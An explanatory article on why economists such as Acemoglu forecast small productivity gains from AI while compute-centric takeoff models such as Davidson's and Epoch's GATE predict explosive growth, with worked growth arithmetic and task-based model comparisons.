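# Why economists and AI takeoff modelers disagree about how fast AI will make the economy grow

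## What do the two groups forecast, and what would explosive growth mean?

Economists and AI researchers disagree about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will make the economy grow. Published forecasts for roughly 2025 to 2035 range from AI adding less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to growth, to world output growing by 30% a year before the decade ends. For comparison, US gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces in a year) has grown by about 3% a year on average since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*.

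The low figures come mostly from economists who start from the tasks AI can do now or soon and the money it saves on them. The high figures come mostly from people who build takeoff models, which are quantitative models of how fast AI capability, and with it the economy, would advance once AI does much of the work of improving AI. The two kinds of model share many parts, which makes the gap between their results harder to understand.

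### The forecasts and their units

The economist Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists fourteen forecasts made between March 2023 and September 2025, with the extra growth per year that each implies. These growth figures are useful but easy to misread, because the forecasters measured different things.

Some forecasters predict GDP. Others predict labor productivity, which is output per hour of work, or total factor productivity (TFP), which the San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* describes as productivity adjusted for the equipment, technology and other resources that workers have. If a bakery buys a second oven and gets more bread out of each hour of work, its labor productivity rises. If it finds a way to bake more bread with the same bakers and ovens, its TFP rises as well. A gain in TFP usually leads to a larger gain in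 GDP, because better technology makes new equipment worth buying. The same forecast can therefore look smaller when quoted as TFP growth than when quoted as GDP growth.

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and winner of the 2024 Nobel prize, has made the lowest of the well-known forecasts. Acemoglu (2025), in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, estimates that over ten years AI will raise TFP by a total of no more than 0.66%, or about 0.07 percentage points a year, and by a total of less than 0.53% after allowing for tasks that are hard to learn. (Some articles quote 0.71%, which comes from the 2024 version of the paper.) According to MIT, his estimate for GDP is a total gain of 1.1 to 1.6% over the same period. His forecast has not changed much since. Lichtenberg (2026), writing in *Fortune* in June, gave it as roughly 0.55% of TFP over the next decade.

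Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, forecast larger gains. *Miracle or Myth?*, a 2024 working paper by Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief, estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labor productivity growth. Over a decade, even the low end of the TFP range adds up to nearly four times Acemoglu's upper estimate. Later estimates are somewhat higher. *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.4 to 1.3 points a year of labor productivity growth in highly exposed countries such as the US and the UK. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) gives up to 0.9 points a year of US TFP growth.

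Cunningham records two business forecasts from 2023. The bank Goldman Sachs expected generative AI to add just under 1.5 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth for ten years, once most businesses have adopted it. In the same study, it expected AI to raise world GDP by a total of 7% over ten years. The consultancy McKinsey forecast a gain of 0.1 to 0.6 points a year in productivity growth across 47 countries, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026).

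Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, estimated AI's effect on growth in two ways. They first calculated that annual growth would rise by 1.3 percentage points if AI boosts productivity as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, or by 0.8 points if it does so as digital technology did in the United States around 2000. They then put their own reading of the evidence into Acemoglu's formula and found that AI would add between 0.07 and 1.24 points to annual TFP growth. Their central estimate was 0.68 points, about ten times Acemoglu's own.

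Other models produce much higher growth rates. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) includes a scenario in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every task people can, arrives within 20 years and output grows by 18% a year. That is the steady rate the economy settles into around full automation, not a forecast for 2035. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, published a model called GATE in 2025. On its default settings, world output is growing by 30% a year by 2035.

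Two public statements are often cited alongside these models. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* that growth could reach 30% a year or more in the coming decade. Moll and Imas (2026) quote both in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* and interpret them as claims about advanced economies.

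| Forecast | Figure | Quantity | Where | Rate or total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | at most 0.66% | TFP | US | total over ten years |
| McKinsey, from Cunningham | 0.1–0.6 points | productivity | 47 countries | extra growth per year |
| OECD, *Miracle or Myth?* | 0.25–0.6 points | TFP | US | extra growth per year, for a decade |
| Aghion and Bunel, Acemoglu's formula | 0.68 points (0.07–1.24) | TFP | advanced economies | extra growth per year, for a decade |
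| Aghion and Bunel, historical parallels | 0.8–1.3 points | labor productivity | advanced economies | extra growth per year, for a decade |
| Goldman Sachs, from Cunningham | just under 1.5 points | labor productivity | US | extra growth per year, for a decade after wide adoption |
| Amodei, from Moll and Imas | 10–15% | GDP | advanced economies | whole growth rate per year |
| Korinek and Suh | 18% | output | a stylised economy | whole growth rate per year, around full automation |
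| Epoch AI's GATE, from Cunningham | 30% | output | world | whole growth rate per year, by 2035 |
| Aschenbrenner, from Moll and Imas | 30% or more | economic growth | advanced economies | whole growth rate per year |

Mixing these units can produce large errors. AI Frontiers describes a 25-fold difference between Acemoglu's 0.71% and Korinek's 18%, but Acemoglu's figure is the total he expects over a decade, while Korinek's is growth in a single year. The ratio of the annual rates is about 250. Even then, the figures aren't directly comparable, because Acemoglu's is a forecast of TFP over the next ten years and Korinek's is the steady rate of GDP growth in a scenario where full automation takes 20 years.

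*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, offers one way around this problem by translating the forecasts into a single model of the US economy up to 2030. GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than it would be without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial one, and 32% higher in the extreme one, where growth has reached 15% a year by then. The paper matches the modest scenario to Acemoglu and the OECD, the substantial one to the 2023 forecasts by banks and consultancies, and the extreme one to GATE and similar work. These matches are rough. The modest scenario reaches the top of Acemoglu's GDP range in about half the time he allows, and the paper groups McKinsey with Goldman Sachs although McKinsey's yearly figure is less than half as large.

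### What the percentages add up to

Because growth compounds, yearly rates are hard to judge intuitively. Moll and Imas suggest first estimating how much richer people will be in 15 years, then calculating the yearly rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time requires growth of 4.7% a year, while becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6%. Another 15 years at 16.6% would make people a hundred times as rich as they were at the start.

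| Growth per year | Years to double | Output after 10 years (today = 1) | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 4.7% | 15 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 16.6% | 4.5 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 | 51 |

An economy that grows by 2% a year is 21.9% larger after a decade. If AI added the 0.07 percentage points a year that Acemoglu estimates, the economy would be 22.7% larger. If it grew by 30% a year, it would be nearly fourteen times its starting size.

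The table makes the high forecasts look easier to reach than they are, because growth has to climb from its current rate. If output is to rise tenfold in 15 years but growth stays at 2% for the first five, growth has to average almost 25% over the other ten. Professionals make mistakes with growth arithmetic too. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives 4.5 years as the doubling time for an economy growing at 15% a year, but the correct figure is about five.

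A higher level of output is also different from a higher rate of growth. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, use the light bulb to explain the difference. Productivity grew faster while electric light was spreading. Once everybody had it, the extra growth stopped, but output per hour stayed permanently higher. Goldman Sachs's 1.5 points a year is a forecast of this kind, worth about 15% more output after ten years. Aghion and Bunel also expect automating the production of goods and services to raise growth only temporarily. Most takeoff modelers instead describe a growth rate that goes up and stays up, or keeps rising.

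### The parts that the models share

Economists usually begin with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The main inputs are labor, meaning people's work, and capital, meaning machines, buildings, computers and the like. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a common textbook form in one of their arguments:

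output = TFP × labor^0.7 × capital^0.3

Doubling both an economy's labor and its capital doubles its output, but doubling only its capital raises output by just 23%, because there are no more people to work with the new machines. These diminishing returns are the usual reason rich countries cannot grow very fast simply by investing more, since they cannot add workers as quickly as they can build factories. AI that does everything a worker does would remove this obstacle, because firms could add labor by building more AI. Moll and Imas accept this argument, although they think double-digit growth is very unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They write that nothing in standard growth theory keeps growth in single digits, and that a slightly extended undergraduate model produces an explosion from ordinary-looking numbers. They object that a real economy is unlikely to meet the conditions.

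The formula above treats labor as a single input, while a task-based model treats output as the result of many tasks, each done by people or machines. In Anthropic's example of a nurse, AI may completely take over charting patients' vital signs and ordering supplies. It can help her draft discharge instructions faster, but it cannot bathe patients. AI's task coverage is the share of all tasks in the economy that it performs, weighted by their economic value.

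Some modelers choose the pace of automation themselves and feed it into the model, which is called exogenous automation. Korinek and Suh, for example, use an index of what machines can do that rises at a fixed rate. Automation in GATE is endogenous, meaning that the model itself generates it. Investment in computing power determines how much work AI can do, and the extra output pays for further investment.

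Coverage alone does not fix the result, because tasks depend on one another. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Take a hospital ward with two tasks, paperwork and bedside care, each accounting for half of its spending. AI makes the paperwork ten times as productive, and the staff at the bedside carry on as before. If the elasticity is one half, the ward's output is

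1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ paperwork + 0.5 ÷ care)

which goes from 1 to about 1.8. However good the paperwork becomes after that, output never passes 2. With an elasticity of one it would rise to about 3.2 and have no ceiling, and if the two tasks were perfect substitutes, to 5.5. Below one, every task is essential, and no quantity of excellent charts makes up for a patient whom nobody has washed.

Spending also shifts. In the first case, paperwork falls from half of the ward's spending to about 9%, and bedside care takes the other 91%. Economists call slowly improving tasks like bedside care weak links, or Baumol bottlenecks after the economist William Baumol, because they limit total output and take a rising share of spending as everything else gets cheaper. These effects matter little for small improvements. By Hulten's theorem, a small productivity gain in one activity raises total output by the gain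 times the activity's share of the economy, so making the paperwork 1% more productive raises the ward's output by half a percent, whatever the elasticity.

Korinek and Suh's scenarios and those of Korinek and colleagues both use an elasticity of one half, so a low elasticity does not by itself distinguish cautious models from dramatic ones. If AI made both bedside care and the ward's other task ten times as productive, the ward's output would rise tenfold at any elasticity. Growth therefore depends heavily on whether AI ever improves the second task as much as the first.

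### Where explosive growth begins

Explosive growth usually means growth of more than 30% a year, roughly ten times what is normal in today's advanced economies. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) applies this threshold to gross world product, the combined GDP of all countries. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same threshold but also require world output to be 30% above its highest level in any earlier year, so a rebound after a catastrophe would not count. Both definitions refer to the world, so a boom in one small country would not count either.

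Other writers use different thresholds for explosive growth. Moll and Imas argue against forecasts of growth above 10% in advanced economies, and have publicized a bet that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. Their baseline, which they decline to call a forecast, is 4 to 5%. So someone can think explosive growth is very unlikely and still expect the economy to grow about twice as fast as it does now.

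The two groups' forecasts also cover different periods. Davidson asks about the years up to 2100. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by the end of the century, but they warn against putting much confidence in that number.

Explosive growth can happen at a constant rate. An economy that expands by 30% every year is growing exponentially. Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate itself keeps rising. If the rate rises fast enough, then mathematically output reaches infinity at a finite date, which is called a singularity. A real economy would run into some limit first, so a singularity is best taken as a warning that the model leaves something out beyond a certain point.

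### Who belongs to which group

One side includes Acemoglu, the OECD's economists, and Ben Moll and Alex Imas. The other includes Tom Davidson, who wrote his 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and their co-authors at Epoch AI. Davidson's later work and GATE are compute-centric takeoff models, in which growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency determines what share of tasks AI can do. Amodei and Aschenbrenner reach similar conclusions in interviews and essays. Moll and Imas suggest that people inside the AI industry may be generalizing from their immediate surroundings, and mention motivated reasoning as another possibility.

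Economists are on both sides of this disagreement, however. Anton Korinek, who has published some of the largest numbers in the literature, is an academic economist, and Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) now identifies him as an economist at Anthropic. Korinek and Philip Trammell surveyed how AI could produce explosive growth under standard growth theory. Basil Halperin, another economist, worked with Korinek and Davidson on a model of research-driven acceleration. Philippe Aghion's estimate in the table above is about one point a year, but he also wrote, with Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, a well-known model in which automating research can lead to a singularity. Aghion and Bunel say their note leaves that channel out.

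Erdil, GATE's lead author, has also written that he does not personally expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years, because his timelines are longer and the model may be wrong. The economists Moll and Imas describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI, but they expect GDP to lag behind an explosion in capabilities. It seems more useful to judge each forecast by its assumptions than by its author's job.

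The two groups disagree first about how many tasks AI will take over. Acemoglu expects firms to automate only about 5% of tasks profitably in the near term, while in GATE the world can automate most tasks within two decades. This gap reflects disagreement about whether the share of automated tasks should rise with computing power, and whether the tasks that only people can do ever run out. The forecasters also differ on how strongly the remaining tasks hold back total output, and on whether growth keeps accelerating once AI does research. Moll and Imas add that slow adoption, a lack of buyers for the extra output and AI-driven cyberattacks could weaken the effect of capable AI on measured GDP. Some of the disagreement may have little to do with economics. Some claims are forecasts for the next ten years, while others describe what follows if AI matches people at nearly everything. People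 also interpret the same model differently depending on how far they already believe the future can depart from the past.

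## How does Acemoglu arrive at less than 1% in ten years?

Acemoglu multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. Haskel and Corrado call this method "task accounting" and note that most forecasts of AI's effect on productivity use it. The forecasts they cite still range from 0.12 percentage points a year of labor productivity growth (Acemoglu's) to 3.5 points (McKinsey's, which seems to include automation technologies besides AI). The method is simple, so most of the disagreement comes from its inputs.

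### From tasks to total productivity

In Acemoglu's task-based model, each task goes to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. The model allows explosive growth, so Acemoglu has to impose a condition on the cost and productivity of machines to keep output finite. Without it, he notes, output can be used to make machines that produce still more output, and the total can become infinite.

In Acemoglu's model, AI can raise output in four ways. It can take over tasks that people do now, help people with the tasks they keep ("task complementarity"), improve the machines in tasks that machines already do ("deepening of automation"), or create new tasks. His estimate covers only the first two.

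To get from single tasks to the whole economy, he uses Hulten's theorem. Total output is the price of each task times its quantity, summed over all tasks. Suppose AI makes one task slightly cheaper. Some workers and machines will then move to other tasks, and prices will change. But if competitive markets had already put workers and machines where they were most useful, moving a few of them gains almost nothing. For a small change, it is enough to count the direct saving:

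TFP gain = share of GDP in the affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

It makes no difference to the gain whether AI replaces an invoicing clerk or helps her work faster.

### Where the numbers come from

Acemoglu estimates the share of tasks exposed to AI using a study by Eloundou and colleagues (2024). They had GPT-4 rate 19,265 tasks from O\*NET, a US database of occupations, by how much of each task language models could do, allowing for software that companies might later build on the models. Acemoglu drops every task rated 50% or less and weights the rest by the wages paid in each occupation. That leaves 20% of the economy's tasks.

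Many of these tasks would cost more to automate than to pay people to do. Svanberg and colleagues (2024) estimated that firms could profitably automate 23% of the tasks exposed to computer vision (AI that interprets images). Acemoglu applies this figure to every kind of AI because he has no equivalent for the others, which he acknowledges is a substantial assumption. He therefore estimates that the tasks firms could profitably automate make up 4.6% of GDP (23% of 20%).

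The cost savings come from two experiments. Noy and Zhang (2023) gave professionals short writing tasks, such as press releases, and those with ChatGPT finished 40% faster. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied customer service staff at a real company, who resolved problems about 14% faster with an AI assistant. The average is 27%. This is a saving on labor only, and labor makes up 53.5% of costs in the exposed work, so the overall saving is 14.4%. The whole calculation is then:

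0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

TFP is therefore 0.66% higher after ten years than it would be without AI. Acemoglu leaves out a third experiment, in which Peng and colleagues (2023) found that programmers with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, finished a task 55.8% faster. He considers that task too narrow and too well suited to the tool to represent other work. Including the experiment would raise the result to 0.89%.

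The older figure of 0.71% differs because the April 2024 draft used a labor share of 0.57. A summary of that draft on Podbean gives a range of 0.55% to 0.71%, so the 0.55% that *Fortune* reported in June 2026 is probably the low end of that range, not a new forecast.

### Easy and hard tasks

Acemoglu regards 0.66% as an upper bound, partly because the experiments tested AI on work that suits it. He calls a task easy to learn if success can be measured reliably and depends in a simple way on what someone does, as in boiling an egg. Finding the cause of a persistent cough is hard because the answer depends on the patient's history and many rare conditions, and there is no large set of cases with known correct answers. AI would have to learn such tasks mostly by copying people, so Acemoglu expects it to perform about as well as the average person, which leaves less room for savings.

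To sort the exposed tasks into easy and hard, Acemoglu and a research assistant first labelled verbs and broad work activities by hand. They labelled "transcribe" and "grade" as easy, and "diagnose" and "hire" as hard. They also labelled 500 individual tasks, then trained a statistical model to classify all 4,089. The model gives maintaining equipment service records a 98% chance of being easy, and interviewing credit card applicants about 10%. Some of the results are doubtful. Acemoglu himself thinks the 67% chance for writing academic papers about climate studies is too high.

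By this method, 72.6% of the exposed work is easy. Nobody had measured the savings on hard tasks, so he assumes a labor saving of 7%, half of what Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in customer service. The affected 4.6% of GDP then splits into two parts:

0.033 × 0.144 + 0.013 × 0.037 ≈ 0.0053

This gives his 0.53%. The 7% is a guess, but the result doesn't depend on it much. If AI saved nothing on hard tasks, the total would be about 0.48%, and if it saved as much on them as on easy ones, the total would go back to 0.66%.

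Acemoglu is also cautious because businesses may be slow to adopt AI, but he leaves this out of the calculation. Less than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, and firms often have to reorganize before a new technology pays off. He cites research suggesting that this can take 20 years or more for digital technologies.

### From TFP to GDP

To turn the TFP gain into a GDP gain, Acemoglu has to estimate how much firms will invest in response. He first assumes that the capital stock grows in proportion to output. Capital receives 43% of income in the US private business sector, so he divides the TFP gain by 0.57. A TFP gain of 0.66% then becomes a GDP gain of 1.16%, and a TFP gain of 0.53% becomes a GDP gain of 0.93%.

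He then uses a fuller model, in which automating a task requires extra equipment, and gets GDP gains of 1.4% with the hard-task adjustment and 1.56% without it. For both figures, he assumes that all the extra investment happens within ten years and doesn't push up the return investors demand. The figures also overstate how much better off people would be, because households have to give up some consumption to pay for the investment.

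### What the estimate leaves out

Acemoglu excludes AI's effect on science, which many takeoff modelers consider the most important channel, because he thinks large scientific advances from AI are unlikely within ten years. He mentions AI systems that predict protein structures and propose new crystals, but does not estimate what they could be worth.

He gives little more explanation for leaving out deepening. He argues that generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software took over. Eloundou and colleagues' data support this, since jobs more exposed to AI tend to be less exposed to robots. But he also says that his estimate applies to all AI, and his own examples of deepening include IT security, inventory control and automated quality checks, all of which better AI could plausibly improve.

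The economists Jones and Tonetti give a reason to think this omission matters. When automation is gradual, firms automate a task when machines and people cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep improving faster than people do. They find that machines have historically improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people across sectors.

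Acemoglu's estimate, by contrast, includes a one-time saving on each task. Suppose machines took over the tasks that make up his 4.6% of GDP and then improved three points a year faster than people. By Hulten's theorem, this would add about 0.14 points a year to TFP growth, roughly twice the annual growth implied by his whole estimate. The comparison is rough, since machines wouldn't take over all of these tasks at once and AI would only assist with many of them. Still, a forecast that includes only the initial saving could leave out much of the benefit, and the amount left out grows over longer periods.

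Of the things his estimate omits, Acemoglu discusses new tasks at the greatest length. He accepts that they could be worth more than the savings on existing tasks, and that they were important for electricity and the internet. For example, AI could help an electrician diagnose a fault in equipment she has never seen. He leaves such gains out because they are hard to measure, because AI companies are concentrating on automation and on making money from personal data, and because the best uses may require new institutions and regulation. He repeated his point about companies' priorities in a later interview with MIT. He said there that he was "trying not to be bearish" and that AI could bring bigger gains if the industry aimed for them.

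This makes his estimate partly a judgment about where the industry is heading. If companies changed direction, the forecast could be wrong even if every number in it were right.

Acemoglu also estimates the effect of harmful new tasks, but he leaves it out of his main estimate. In an experiment by Bursztyn and colleagues (2023), students valued TikTok and Instagram at an average of $53 a month when others were using them, but would have paid $19 a month to get everyone they knew, including themselves, off the apps. Acemoglu divides 19 by 53 and applies the ratio to online advertising, social media and cyberattacks, which he puts at 2% of GDP. He concludes that AI could add 2% to measured GDP this way while making people worse off by the equivalent of 0.72% of consumption. He calls the exercise very speculative. It relies on students' views of two apps, and he offers no matching estimate for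 useful new tasks.

### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel use Acemoglu's formula and get about ten times his result. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists both sets of inputs side by side, so readers can see how changing only one input affects Acemoglu's 0.66%.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Acemoglu's ten-year gain with only this input changed |
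|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% |
| Share of exposed tasks profitable to automate | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% |
| Labor cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% |
| Labor share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 | |

The first two rows explain most of the gap because together they determine how much of the economy AI affects, which is 4.6% for Acemoglu and 30% for Aghion and Bunel. The larger cost saving explains much less, and the labor share hardly any.

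Exposure is the weakest part of Aghion and Bunel's case. They cite three studies, two of which put the exposed share at 18.5% and 19.9%. They choose the third, by Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023), which measures exposure by the abilities a job requires instead of its tasks and finds about 60% exposed in the US. A measure this broad probably includes a lot of work that AI helps with only a little, yet Aghion and Bunel apply the savings from experiments on well-suited tasks to all of it. Using 20% and keeping their other inputs would lower their estimate from 0.68 percentage points a year to 0.23.

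Their argument about profitability is better. They point out that the 23% from Svanberg and colleagues is based on costs at the time of the study, so using it for the next decade assumes that AI won't get cheaper. In the same study, the share rises to about 50% after ten years if costs fall by 22% a year, the rate at which Besiroglu and Hobbhahn (2022) found computing costs were falling. If costs halve every year, it reaches about 80%.

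Acemoglu replies that cheaper chips don't reduce the cost of a task by the same proportion, because firms also have to pay for programming and data. He considers even a 10% annual fall in costs aggressive, although it would raise his estimate only to about 0.9%. The other costs are a good reason to assume that the cost of a task falls more slowly than the price of chips, but his main estimate assumes no decline.

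Aghion and Bunel also interpret the same experiments differently from Acemoglu. The customer service staff improved by 14% in their first month with the assistant and by about 25% after three months. Aghion and Bunel use the later figure and include the programmers, for an average gain of 40%. The later figure seems more suitable for a ten-year forecast, because most workers will have used these tools for much longer than a month by then. Including the programmers is harder to justify, for the reason Acemoglu gives.

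Aghion and Bunel call 0.68 points their median estimate, but it uses an exposure figure near the top of their 18.5% to 68% range and a cost saving at the top of their 27% to 40% range.

### Small changes and old measurements

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes and fails badly for large ones, so economists worry about using it for a technology that could change a great deal. On the hospital ward where AI makes paperwork ten times as productive, the theorem would predict a 450% rise in output, but output would actually rise by about 80%.

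For changes as small as those Acemoglu considers, however, the error is tiny. If 4.6% of the economy becomes 14.4% cheaper and the elasticity is one half, the exact gain is 0.69% instead of 0.66%. With Aghion and Bunel's inputs, the exact gain is 7.7% instead of 6.8%.

The newer scenarios from Korinek and colleagues include much larger gains, so they are a harder test of the approximation. In the extreme scenario, according to the MIT Stone Center, AI can affect 50% of tasks and firms use it in 60% of the cases where it applies, so it does 30% of the economy's work. Its cost per task is about 55% lower than a person's. Multiplying the inputs gives a TFP gain of 14.4% by 2030, compared with the 13.4% that Korinek and colleagues publish, so the approximation works reasonably well even for gains twenty times as large as Acemoglu's. In their modest scenario, AI does 4% of the work, slightly less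 than Acemoglu assumes, and TFP rises by 0.7% in six years.

A bigger problem is that his inputs are old. The writing experiment used ChatGPT-3.5, and the programmers in the experiment he excluded used a tool based on GPT-3. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports experiments with consulting, data analysis and management tasks, in which people with AI were 1.81 times as productive as people without it. Each year of progress in AI models cut the time per task by 8%.

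Someone 1.81 times as productive needs 45% less time to do the same work. In Acemoglu's formula, with everything else unchanged, that time saving raises the ten-year TFP gain from 0.66% to 1.1%. After five more years of progress at 8% a year, the time saved would reach 64% and the TFP gain would reach 1.6%.

Usage data suggest even larger savings. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post, compares Acemoglu's estimate with one from Anthropic that uses records of what people do with its AI model Claude. In these records, people finish tasks 9 to 12 times as fast, compared with 1.2 to 1.6 times in the experiments, and Anthropic estimates 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points of productivity growth a year. People presumably bring Claude the tasks it is good at, so these speedups probably don't apply to the rest of their work.

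Experiments can exaggerate the savings too. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas points out that researchers often tell participants to use the tool and train them to use it well. Few employers do as much, so ordinary workers may save less time.

But better measurements of the savings could raise Acemoglu's estimate of the TFP gain to at most about 2.5% over ten years. His formula gives that figure if AI does all the labor in the affected tasks for free, because those tasks make up 4.6% of GDP and labor is about half of their cost. He says that only a larger share of affected tasks would make a sizable difference. His formula takes that share as given, whereas in compute-centric models it grows with computing power.

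## How do compute-centric models arrive at growth of 30% a year?

In compute-centric models, the extra output that AI produces pays for more computing power, which automates more tasks. This loop can produce very fast growth because an economy can expand its stock of computers by investing more, which it can't do with its human workforce.

### Labor that an economy can build

Growth from investment alone normally fades because machines multiply faster than workers. If firms could buy AI systems that do everything a worker does, doubling both machines and AI workers would double output, a property economists call constant returns to scale.

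If people save a fixed share of output and spend it on machines and AI workers that never wear out, then

growth rate = saving rate × yearly output per dollar of machines and AI workers

Output grows at the same rate as the stock of machines and AI workers, so output per dollar of these inputs stays the same and growth settles at a steady rate. An economy that saves 20% of its output and gets $1.50 of output a year from each dollar of these inputs grows by 30% a year.

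Whether $1.50 is realistic depends mostly on what an AI worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu start from an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 computer operations a second. At the hardware prices they use, a system that matches the brain costs about $15,000. Using this cost and US figures of 165 million workers and $70 trillion of capital, they find that growth reaches 30% a year if people save about 20% of output. Western countries have saved that much in the past, and several East Asian countries have saved far more.

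The growth estimate depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker. In their formula, growth falls to about 6% a year if an AI worker costs ten times as much, and rises to about 150% if it costs a tenth as much. High estimates of the brain's computing power are ten times the one they use, and they agree that explosive growth looks unlikely at current prices if those estimates are right. They also leave out the cost of robots. An industrial robot for spot welding costs about $100,000, and if every AI worker needed one, growth would be about 7%. But the price of computing halves roughly every two and a half years, so the same AI worker would cost a sixteenth as much after a decade.

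Growth also depends on how fast capital wears out. Erdil and Besiroglu treat wear as negligible in their main calculation, but in Epoch's later model, GATE, computing hardware wears out at 30% a year and other capital at 6.5%. With those rates and 20% saving, the same formula gives growth of about 9% instead of 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu note that an economy could make up for wear of 30% a year by saving 40% of its output, a rate some East Asian countries have reached. They also find that delays of a few years between investing and having working AI systems reduce growth only slightly.

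Nobody knows how much people would save in such an economy. In their 2020 review of growth models with AI, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek point out that AI could raise saving by making investment more rewarding and by moving income towards rich people, who save more. But people who expect to be much richer soon also have less reason to save now.

### Growth that keeps accelerating

So far we have assumed that technology stays the same. If AI workers also do research, growth can speed up. A better chip design can be used in every factory at once, so an economy that doubles its machines and workers and also improves its designs produces more than twice as much. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

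How much more depends on how hard new ideas are to find. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate for the US by Bloom and colleagues (2020), which implies that doubling research effort eventually raises technology by about 25%. If doubling all the physical inputs would otherwise double output, it now multiplies output by about 2.5. Output per dollar of inputs therefore rises as the economy expands, and so does the growth rate. Under the same estimate, growth still accelerates when land or other fixed resources are scarce, as long as output rises by at least 0.68% for every 1% increase in the inputs that people can build.

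Erdil and Besiroglu see this as the return of an old pattern. For most of history, more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and more ideas raised output. This feedback ended when families stopped having more children as they got richer, which Davidson dates to around 1900. AI would restore it, because extra output could buy extra AI researchers. This account explains why growth sped up over the centuries and then stopped speeding up, but data for the distant past are poor, and some economists think institutions explain the history better. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that these problems should reduce confidence that a larger AI workforce will lead to explosive growth.

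Trammell and Korinek review both kinds of model. In Erdil and Besiroglu's summary, the review's results range from a moderate rise in growth to a singularity, depending on how well machines replace people and whether the machines improve research.

Erdil and Besiroglu add a third argument, which requires neither AI research nor a permanently higher growth rate. Suppose AI does 90% of tasks in practically unlimited quantities and everybody moves to the remaining 10%. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, output rises a hundredfold. Spread evenly over ten years, that is 58% growth a year, after which growth would stop. They consider this their weakest argument, partly because "practically unlimited" is a demanding assumption. They estimate that the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million AI workers as capable as people, while the world has about 3.6 billion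 human workers.

### Davidson's model: from 20% of tasks to all of them

These calculations begin with AI that can already replace workers, whereas Davidson tries to predict how fast AI will reach that point. *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (Open Philanthropy, 2023) estimates the time between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned from them in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. Cognitive tasks are those that people could in principle do remotely or that the brain does, so they include a plumber's decision about which pipe to replace. Davidson counts a task as one AI could automate if there is enough hardware to replace everyone doing it and firms could profitably make the switch within a year if they prioritized it.

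Davidson assumes that some quantity of computing power would have been enough to train AGI even with the algorithms of 2020. His median guess is 10^36 operations. Better algorithms reduce the amount needed, which he counts as an increase in effective compute:

effective compute in the largest training run = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

If algorithms become twice as efficient, chips perform twice as many operations per dollar, and a company spends five times as much on chips, effective compute rises twentyfold.

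He then guesses how much more effective compute AI needs to go from doing 20% of cognitive tasks to doing 100%. His best guess is 10,000 times as much, or four orders of magnitude, but he considers anything from one to eight orders plausible. He calls this increase the effective FLOP gap, after "floating-point operation", the unit of computing work. Finally, he calculates how fast the world crosses the gap.

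| Davidson's calculation | Years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple version: four orders of magnitude at about half of one a year | 8 |
| Full model, with investment by people only | 12 |
| Full model, with AI also speeding up research and the economy | 5 |
| Median of many runs with varied inputs | 3 |

The most informative comparison is between the second and third rows, where the time falls from 12 years to 5 because AI does part of the work of improving chips and algorithms and enlarges the economy that pays for them. The median is lower still, at about three years, partly because in some runs AI automates its own research sooner than other work. The change takes less than 0.8 years in a tenth of Davidson's runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. His personal estimates have the same median but a longer tail, with a 10% chance that the change takes more than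 20 years.

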